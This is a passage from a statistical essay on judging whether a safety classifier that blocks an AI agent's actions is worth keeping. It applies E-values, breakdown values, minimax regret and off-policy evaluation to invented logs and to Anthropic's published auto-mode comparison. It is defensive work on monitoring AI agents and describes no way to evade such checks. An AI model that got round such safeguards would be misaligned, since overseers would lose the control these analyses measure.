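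I would use a benchmark to reject small caps, but not large ones. If backup status alone changes the odds of a block by a factor of 3.5, an analyst who sets L at 1.5 should explain why the remaining hidden information has so much less effect. A small benchmark is less informative, because the log may not record the information that affects blocking.

### Reporting the breakdown value

Instead of choosing a cap, an analyst can also report the breakdown value, the smallest cap at which the conclusion could fail, and let readers judge whether hidden influence that strong is plausible. Rambachan and colleagues reported this value for a credit score that seemed more accurate for richer applicants.

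In the invented log, the claim that fewer than one block in ten prevented harm holds for every risk ratio below 50. Because the 0.2% harm rate has sampling error, this breakdown value could be as low as 44 or as high as 58. The claim that most blocks prevented harm needs a ratio above 250 (author's arithmetic). Reporting both values is fairer, since an engineer who dislikes the safeguard would naturally quote the first and its designer the second.

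A breakdown value of 50 is modest for a safeguard, because published error rates imply odds ratios above 1,000, at least on test cases that are easy to tell apart. In medicine, 50 would settle most disputes, since most people already doubted that a hidden confounder could reach Cornfield's factor of nine for smoking. The breakdown value also depends on how rare harm is. If 2% of allowed actions did harm instead of 0.2%, the claim about one block in ten would fail at a ratio of 5, not 50. Operators therefore can't compare breakdown values without also comparing harm rates.

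### The E-value of Anthropic's flagged-session comparison

VanderWeele and Ding proposed a standard breakdown value for studies that compare two groups. Their *E-value* is the smallest strength that a hidden factor would need to explain away the whole difference, assuming that it is linked equally strongly to the treatment and to the outcome. Both links are risk ratios, measured after adjusting for recorded features. If one group's risk is RR times the other's, and RR is above 1, then

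E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

VanderWeele and Ding's main example is a Brazilian study in which infants fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infection as infants fed only breast milk. The E-value for that ratio is 7.2. The study hadn't adjusted for smoking, which might both discourage breastfeeding and harm infants. They use a second formula to see how much that could matter. If a hidden factor is *a* times as common in one group and multiplies the risk by *b*, it can account for a ratio of at most ab / (a + b − 1). Smoking that was twice as common among mothers who didn't breastfeed and quadrupled the risk of death could account for a ratio of at most 1.6, which would lower 3.9 only to 2.4.

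Anthropic published a comparison of this kind as evidence for auto mode, using flagged sessions graded by a model. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The risk ratio is 2.6 and the E-value is about 4.7 (author's arithmetic). A hidden factor could explain the whole gap if it were 4.7 times as common among the manually approved sessions and made serious harm 4.7 times as likely.

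A much smaller imbalance is enough if the factor has a strong effect on harm. Access to production systems is one such factor, because Anthropic counted only production-level harm as serious, and an agent without that access can rarely do that much damage. Suppose that 12% of flagged sessions with production access contained serious unrequested harm in either mode, and that no other sessions did. If 52.5% of the manually approved sessions and 20% of the auto mode sessions had production access, the rates would be exactly 6.3% and 2.4% (author's arithmetic). Production access would then be only 2.6 times as common in the manually approved sessions as in the auto mode sessions.

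Users have a reason to sort themselves this way, because the same post from Anthropic recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Anyone who follows that advice moves dangerous work into manual approval and makes manual approval look worse. An E-value of 4.7 is therefore weak evidence here, although it would be fairly strong where no single factor could dominate the outcome. VanderWeele and Ding also point out that when two studies have equal E-values, the one that adjusted for more recorded features is more robust, and Anthropic reports its two rates unadjusted.

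The E-value addresses only confounding. VanderWeele and Ding state that it does not assess selection bias or measurement error, and both could affect Anthropic's comparison. The rates are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flagged. Suppose each mode had 24 seriously harmful sessions among 100,000 and the pipeline caught all of them. If it flagged 381 manually approved sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions in total, the rates would again be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe (author's arithmetic). Anthropic also drew the sessions only from accounts that had opted in to data use for training and analysis, and those accounts may not represent its other users.

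Errors by the grading model could distort the ratio in either direction. If it wrongly labelled 2% of harmless sessions as seriously harmful in both modes, and made no other errors, the true rates would be about 4.4% and 0.4%, a wider gap than the published one (author's arithmetic). If it judged actions more harshly in manually approved sessions, the true gap would be narrower.

Anthropic did not publish the number of sessions either. VanderWeele and Ding recommend a second E-value for the confidence limit closest to no difference, and calculating it requires the session counts. It would be about 1.5 with 300 sessions in each group, 2.7 with 1,000 and 4.0 with 10,000 (author's arithmetic). The study with paid testers avoids the sorting problem but measures only recall.

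### Taking the number from outside data

A measurement can replace part of the judgement that benchmarks and breakdown values leave to the reader. Byun and colleagues estimated the risk of death without Paxlovid from deaths before the drug was available, assuming that this risk stayed the same between the two periods. Their reasoning needs no cap if harm is common. For example, if 90 of 100 patients would die untreated and doctors treat 50, at least 40 of the treated patients would have died without treatment. Harm from agents' actions is far too rare for this reasoning to give a useful lower limit, so an operator has to use outside data to set the parameter instead.

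Rambachan and colleagues show how to do that. They cap the difference in outcomes between selected and unselected cases. They think the influence of hidden information on past decisions is hard to reason about, because the final decision often comes from several people in turn, as when a bank offers a loan and the applicant accepts it. Auto mode's verdicts also come from several stages. They show that proxy outcomes and random assignment of decision-makers each imply particular limits on the difference, so the analyst doesn't have to invent one. In the earlier example of a strict and a lenient approver, the strict approver's precision was between 7% and 17%, based on the two records. Its allowed actions did harm 0.56% of the time, so the risk ratio was between about 13 and 31 (author's arithmetic). A cap of 3 would have excluded every value the data allowed.

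A small random release can supply an odds ratio for later use. In the example of 50 released actions, ten did harm, which gave a precision of 20% and an interval of 11% to 33%. Suppose that six months later the agent proposes half as many harmful actions, and the operator doesn't want to repeat the test. If the classifier still catches the same share of harmful actions and blocks the same share of harmless ones, about 50 of 450 blocks now stop harm. Precision has fallen to 11%, so the operator can't reuse the old 20%, but the odds ratio is about 125 in both periods (author's arithmetic).

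The odds ratio is therefore the better number to reuse. The original test gave a range of about 62 to 246, which, with the new harm rate of 0.1% among allowed actions, implies a precision of 6% to 20% (author's arithmetic). This still assumes that the classifier behaves the same way on new actions as on old ones. That assumption fails if the classifier is updated or if the agent's remaining harmful actions are the hardest to recognise.

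## Using an interval to keep, tighten or loosen a safeguard

Even after using these methods, an operator may know only that block precision is between 6% and 20%, or between 0 and 100% if they assumed nothing. A range can be enough to decide what to do with the safeguard, because the decision usually depends only on whether precision is above or below one threshold. That threshold depends on how harmful it is to block an acceptable action compared with allowing a bad one.

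### Break-even precision

Let c be the average cost of a mistaken block, such as the user's lost time, and d the average damage done by a harmful action that runs. Per blocked action, keeping the blocks costs (1 − p)c, where p is the precision, and releasing them costs pd. Keeping them is cheaper if pd > (1 − p)c, which means

p > c / (c + d).

The right-hand side is the *break-even precision*, which is 1/201, or about 0.5%, if one harm is as bad as 200 mistaken blocks. Three harmful actions among the 500 blocks in the invented log would then be enough to justify all 500 (author's arithmetic). Nearly the whole range from 0 to 100% supports keeping the safeguard, so anyone who wants to remove it has to argue that at most two of the 500 blocks stopped harm. This doesn't mean that keeping it is 99.5% likely to be right, because the range doesn't show how likely each value is.

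The table gives the break-even precision for other costs. Its last column uses the 20% to 60% range that the logging-only period implied (author's arithmetic).

| Damage of one harm, in mistaken blocks (d/c) | Break-even precision | Harmful actions needed among 500 blocks | Decision if precision is 20% to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 333 | Remove |
| 1 | 50% | 250 | Depends on the precision |
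| 4 | 20% | 100 | Keep |
| 20 | 4.8% | 24 | Keep |
| 200 | 0.5% | 2.5 | Keep |
| 499 | 0.2% | 1 | Keep |

People can disagree about how bad a harm is and still often reach the same decision about a safeguard. Suppose one engineer thinks an average harm is as bad as 10 mistaken blocks and another thinks it is as bad as 400. If the safeguard's precision is between 20% and 60%, both should keep it, because even at 20% it makes only four mistaken blocks for each correct one. The exact precision matters only to someone who thinks an average harm is less bad than four mistaken blocks.

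There is also a limit to how large d can sensibly be. Allowed actions in the log do harm 0.2% of the time, so if d were more than 499 times c, blocking ordinary actions at random would be better than allowing them (author's arithmetic). An operator who believes d is that large should stop running the agent. This assumes that needlessly blocking an ordinary action is about as bad as needlessly blocking a flagged one.

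The estimate of d has to use the same definition of harm as the precision. Suppose 100 of the 500 blocks each prevented the loss of a scratch file, which would have done as much damage as two mistaken blocks, and another prevented a disaster as damaging as 5,000. Counting both kinds as harm gives a precision of 20.2%, an average damage (d) of about 51 and a break-even precision of 1.9%. Counting only the disaster gives a precision of 0.2% and a break-even of 0.02%. The safeguard is worth keeping under either definition, but an analyst who compared the 0.2% precision with the 1.9% break-even would remove it (author's arithmetic).

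### Minimax regret when the range includes the break-even

If the whole range is on one side of the break-even point, the decision is settled. If the range includes that point, the operator needs a rule for choosing. Manski favours minimax regret, which picks the option that, in its worst case, falls least short of the best possible choice.

Let t be the break-even precision. Blocking costs (1 − p)c − pd more than releasing, which simplifies to (c + d)(t − p). Keeping the safeguard is a mistake only if p is below t, and the mistake costs most at the low end of the range. Removing it is a mistake only if p is above t, and that costs most at the high end. The largest regrets per blocked action are therefore

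keeping: (c + d)(t − low end), removing: (c + d)(high end − t).

The operator should keep the safeguard if the midpoint of the range exceeds the break-even t, because keeping then has the smaller maximum regret (t − low end < high end − t). This rule uses the midpoint because regret grows in proportion to the distance from the break-even.

With no assumptions, the safeguard's precision could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The midpoint is 50%, so the rule keeps the safeguard whenever a harm is worse than a mistaken block. This is a weak test, because an untested safeguard that blocked at random would have the same range and would pass. Its precision would be 0.2%, below the break-even of 0.5%, so the rule would remove it if the operator knew it blocked at random.

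The cap is an assumption about hidden information, and a bad choice can reverse the decision. With no recorded features, Tan's model at L = 2 puts precision between 0.1% and 0.4%, entirely below the 0.5% needed to keep the safeguard, so an analyst who borrowed that cap from medicine would switch the safeguard off. At L = 5, the range is 0.04% to 1%, and its midpoint of 0.52% is just high enough to keep the safeguard (author's arithmetic).

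A more familiar criterion, maximin, picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose precision is between 0 and 0.8% and d is 200 times c. Removing the safeguard could cost 1.6c per blocked action, while keeping it costs at most c, so maximin favors keeping it. Minimax regret favors removing it, because keeping it could cost c more than the best choice, while removing it could cost only about 0.6c more (author's arithmetic). Manski (2025) argues in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* that a decision with small maximum regret is close to the best one whatever the truth is. Maximin is easier to apply to estimated ranges. Rambachan and colleagues show that applying a simple threshold to their estimated bounds gives nearly the maximin choice in large samples.

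### Blocking only some of the flagged actions

Minimax regret can also recommend a mixture. *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski, 2009) imagines a fatal disease, x-pox, with two treatments. One works, nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. A health agency can give everyone the same treatment and save either the whole population or nobody, or it can give each treatment to half the population and be certain to save half. Manski compares the second policy to an investor splitting money between stocks and bonds, and says one can reasonably argue for either policy.

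For a safeguard, the mixture blocks a random share of flagged actions and releases the rest. Blocking a share s reduces the largest regret from blocking to s times its full value, and the largest regret from releasing to (1 − s) times its full value. The worst case is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

s = (high end − t) / (high end − low end).

If precision is between 0 and 1% and d is 200 times c, the operator should block about half of the flagged actions. The largest regret for 500 flagged actions is then about 250c, compared with about 500c for blocking all or none of them. If precision could be anything from 0 to 100%, an operator following the formula would block 99.5% and release two or three of the 500 (author's arithmetic).

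Manski adds that the case for splitting patients between treatments is stronger when they arrive in waves, because results from the early patients show which treatment works. Releasing flagged actions at random has the same benefit, but if only two or three of every 500 are released, collecting 50 outcomes would take about two million proposed actions (author's arithmetic). An operator who wants to learn the safeguard's precision should release more than the formula suggests.

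The mixture raises an ethical problem. Two customers whose agents propose the same deletion could be treated differently, and one could lose data because of a random draw. *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* (Manski, 2025) discusses whether society might prefer to treat people equally. Manski points out that a community can split treatments among its patients, but a patient can't split their own. Similarly, a company that sells a safeguard to thousands of customers can average out the losses, but a customer with one production database can't.

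The recommendation to split also depends on technical choices. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) finds that if the planner minimises average squared regret, the best rule is always a mixture, however narrow the range. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) shows that several different rules can be minimax-regret optimal for the same problem. *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Incomplete Data and Many Treatments* (Stoye, 2007) finds that with three or more options, none of which is clearly worse than another, the minimax-regret rule may assign everyone the same one. An operator choosing between keeping, tightening and loosening a safeguard has three options, so a mixture isn't guaranteed to be best.

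### When mistaken blocks make users switch the safeguard off

The break-even of 0.5% holds only if a mistaken block does no harm beyond the interruption. Users who get too many mistaken blocks may turn the safeguard off, and then it can't prevent any harmful actions.

Suppose precision is 20%, d is 200 times c, each mistaken block has a 1% chance of making the user turn the safeguard off, and a user who does so loses the next 100 blocks. The average block is worth 0.2 × 200c − 0.8c = 39.2c, so the user loses 3,920c by turning the safeguard off. A 1% chance of that adds 39.2c to the expected loss from each mistaken block, which raises the break-even precision from 0.5% to about 17%. With a 0.1% chance, it rises to 2.4% (author's arithmetic).

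The higher break-even, 17%, applies when deciding whether to keep a particular kind of block. If 5% of the blocks from one rule in the classifier's policy are right, the rule is worth keeping at a break-even of 0.5% but not at 17%, because its mistakes could lead users to turn off the safeguard and lose the better blocks too. The risk of users turning it off isn't a reason to remove the whole safeguard, because a user who does so ends up in the same position as if it had been removed. The exception is a user who would have approved commands by hand if the safeguard had never existed, but who now runs the agent with no checks.

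An operator can't read a safeguard's precision from the logs, but can count how often users switch it off by changing modes soon after a block. Some of those users would have changed modes anyway.

### Tightening and loosening

D'Amour's loan example showed that records already contain the outcomes of cases that a stricter rule would newly refuse. Suppose a stricter version of the safeguard would block another 300 actions in the invented log. All 300 ran, and 45 did harm, so the precision of the extra blocks is 15%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 19%. Tightening is worthwhile if one harm is worse than 5.7 mistaken blocks (255/45). If one harm is as bad as 200 mistaken blocks, the net benefit of tightening is equivalent to avoiding 8,745 mistaken blocks (author's arithmetic).

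These figures don't depend on any assumption about the 500 earlier blocks, but they do assume that the operator noticed the harm done by allowed actions. They also don't account for what the agent does after a new block, and it might cause the same harm another way. An operator who wrote the stricter rule after studying those 45 incidents should test it on a later log, because the rule will look better on the log used to write it.

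Suppose a looser version would release 200 of the 500 blocked actions. Because none of them ran, releasing them could add anywhere from 0 to 200 harms to the 199 already in the log. If d is 200 times c, the release lowers total loss by 200c at best and raises it by 40,000c at worst. A single harmful action among the 200 would outweigh the benefit, because it would add 200c while avoiding the other 199 mistaken blocks would remove only 199c (author's arithmetic).

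To be 95% confident that the harm rate is below the break-even of 0.5%, an operator would have to release about 600 such actions without harm, three times as many as the log contains. Loosening a safeguard takes fewer releases when the worst result is mild. If that result is an hour spent restoring a folder, and this is as bad as five mistaken blocks, the break-even is 17%, and 17 harmless releases in a row are enough (author's arithmetic). Assuming that harm changes gradually with the score can also narrow the range for actions that scored just above a threshold.

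*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) studies the same problem in systems such as recommenders, where the rule that produced the log never took some of the actions a new rule would take. Offline policy evaluation usually reweights logged outcomes, but an action that never ran has no outcome to reweight, so the calculation in effect gives it a value of zero. If harm counts as 1 and no harm as 0, the 200 released actions then look harmless, and the looser rule appears to cause the same 199 harms with 200 fewer interruptions.

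Sachdeva and colleagues prove that unlimited data doesn't remove this error. A method that picks the best-looking rule can fall short of the best one by as much as the range of possible outcomes times the largest share of any candidate rule's choices that the old rule never made. For the looser safeguard that share is 0.2%, which gives the same 200 harms per 100,000 actions. In experiments with image-classification and credit-card data, the naive method did much worse when they shifted the outcomes from a 0 to 1 scale to a −1 to 0 scale, which made zero the best possible result. A log that records harms as losses uses the second kind of scale.

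The researchers tested three remedies. Forbidding every action the old rule never took performed poorly, and for a safeguard it would mean never loosening the rule. Filling in the missing outcomes worked better with a statistical model's predictions than with worst-case assumptions, but this method became less accurate as the model received less information. The researchers recommend limiting the share of choices in which a new rule may take an action the log doesn't cover. An operator could consider only looser rules that release at most 20 previously blocked actions per 100,000, which caps the added harm at 20 harmful actions per 100,000. The experiments measured average performance, so they provide little evidence of how well this works when one released action could be a disaster.

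### Why the difference between two rules can be known

Let h again be the number of harmful actions among the 500 blocks. The current safeguard's total loss is 199d for the harms it allows plus (500 − h)c for its mistaken blocks. The stricter one's is 154d + (755 − h)c. We can't calculate either total without knowing h, but subtracting the stricter safeguard's total from the current one's cancels h and leaves 45d − 255c, the benefit of tightening. h cancels because both versions block the same 500 actions, so those actions add the same amount to each total.

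Calculating a range for each version and then subtracting the ranges loses this advantage. The current safeguard's recall is between 0 and 71.5%, and the stricter one's is between 22.6% and 78.0%, so subtracting the ranges gives a change of anywhere from −49 to +78 percentage points. But h must be the same number in both calculations, which means recall improves by 45/(199 + h), or between 6 and 23 points. Tightening raises precision if it is currently below 15% and lowers it, by up to 32 points, if it is above 15% (author's arithmetic). Tightening can therefore be the right decision even when it lowers precision.

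Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, developed this idea into a general method that bounds the difference between two decision rules directly. It works with whatever assumption the analyst prefers about cases with missing outcomes, including Tan's and Rosenbaum's caps. They prove that the direct range is narrower than the one found by subtracting the two rules' separate ranges for accuracy, for error rates and for the share of unselected cases that were rightly left out. A safeguard's unselected cases are the actions it blocks, so the last measure is its block precision. The direct range has no such advantage for harm rates among allowed actions, because the actions that both rules block don't affect those rates.

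Guerdan and colleagues' main example is a programme of extra care for high-risk patients, which they studied using a synthetic version of a dataset of about 48,000 records. Doctors had decided whom to enrol with the help of an algorithm's risk score, and the researchers tested whether the algorithm alone would have done better. Subtracting ranges gave an inconclusive answer for every group except patients aged 65 and over. The direct range showed that the algorithm alone would have been worse at leaving out the right patients, for every group except White patients under 65. The researchers caution that the synthetic data and narrow scope are not enough for a conclusive verdict on the real programme.

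Because people may dispute the costs of the two mistakes, they also plot the difference in expected cost against the ratio between those costs. Direct comparison helped most where turning away a sick patient was about ten times as costly as enrolling a healthy one. At that ratio, it showed that using the algorithm alone would have a higher expected cost. An operator could draw the same plot for a safeguard, so that each reader could look up the result for the ratio they think is right.

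In small samples, the method's range contained the true difference less often than the wider subtracted range, which left more room for estimation error. Guerdan and colleagues also assume that the new rule uses only recorded information, and note that ranges tend to be uninformative otherwise. A new classifier that reads files the log doesn't contain would break that assumption unless the operator can run it on the original inputs.

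### Replacing one classifier with another

An upgrade usually adds some blocks and removes others. Suppose a new classifier adds the 300 blocks but stops blocking the 200. If k of the 200 are harmful and d is 200 times c, the benefit is 8,945c − 201ck, which is positive if k is at most 44. The result could range from a gain of 8,945c to a loss of 31,255c, so an operator using minimax regret would reject the upgrade. The operator can instead block whatever either classifier blocks, for a known gain of 8,745c (author's arithmetic).

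Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints*, tested this kind of compromise on programs that choose which software tool an agent should use. The working paper, by a Microsoft researcher, has not been peer reviewed. The relevant experiments use 1,930 public tasks in which a program must pick the right function for a user's request, or none if no function fits. A correct choice scores 1, a wrong one −1 and abstaining 0. Li knew all the answers but revealed only the outcome of one randomly sampled choice per task, as in a real log. In five of the 15 runs, the sampling gave some functions no chance of being chosen.

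In those five runs, Li could not determine the exact average score of either the new program or the old one, a simple text-matching program, and the range for the difference between them was 0.13 wide on average. Li then made the new program defer to the old one wherever they disagreed and at least one of their choices had no chance of appearing in the log. This shrank the range to a single value in all five runs. When the new program instead abstained whenever the log had no evidence, the range widened to 0.21, because abstaining where the old program would act counts as a disagreement.

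Even so, the new program was not certified as better in any of the 15 runs, because the lower limit on the improvement never rose above zero. The remaining uncertainty came from sampling error, not missing outcomes. Li's test sets contained only 57 to 132 tasks each, because similar functions had to be kept from appearing in both training and testing. An operator with a log of 100,000 actions has a better chance of certifying an improvement, provided that the two versions disagree often enough to observe some harm.

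Li's simulated business tasks also show that caution can lower a program's score substantially without reducing unsafe outcomes. In one setting with unreliable information, a program that acted on 74% of tasks had unsafe outcomes on 0.81% of them. A more cautious variant acted on only 43% and had unsafe outcomes on 0.88%, and its average score was 0.34, compared with 0.50 for the first program. The score subtracts twice as much for an unsafe outcome as it adds for a success, and Li calls these weights subjective. They imply a break-even precision of about 33% if fees are ignored (author's arithmetic).

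All these comparisons treat each action separately, although hidden influences on successive decisions can multiply over a whole session.

### A template for reporting

A report on a safeguard's blocks can be short. The table gives six entries for the invented log, both without assumptions and with the logging-only period (author's arithmetic).

| Entry | Log alone | With the logging-only period |
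|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 500 of 100,000 actions | 500 of 100,000 actions |
| Assumption | None | Between 0.3% and 0.5% of proposed actions are harmful |
| Block precision | 0 to 100% | 20% to 60% |
| Prevented harm | 0 to 500 actions | 101 to 301 actions |
| Break-even precision | 0.5%, if one harm equals 200 mistaken blocks | 0.5%, if one harm equals 200 mistaken blocks |
| Breakdown value | None, since a precision of 0 fits the log | Keeping stops paying if the base rate is below about 0.2015% |

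A report on a safeguard should specify whether the block count includes retries of the same action as separate blocks, and it should give the harm threshold next to the precision. The assumption behind the interval should be in plain words, so that a reader who knows the agent can reject it. Prevented harm should be listed separately, because a stricter rule can increase it while lowering precision. The break-even should always appear with the cost ratio used to calculate it, so that a reader who disagrees with the ratio can substitute another.

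The breakdown value needs the most care. In the second column, the base rate would have to fall from at least 0.3% to about 0.2015% before keeping the safeguard stopped being worthwhile. That margin may be less comfortable than it looks, because allowed actions alone account for 0.199%, and the case for the safeguard depends entirely on how far the true base rate exceeds that figure. If the base rate has fallen since the logging-only period, the difference could be much smaller than the report suggests.
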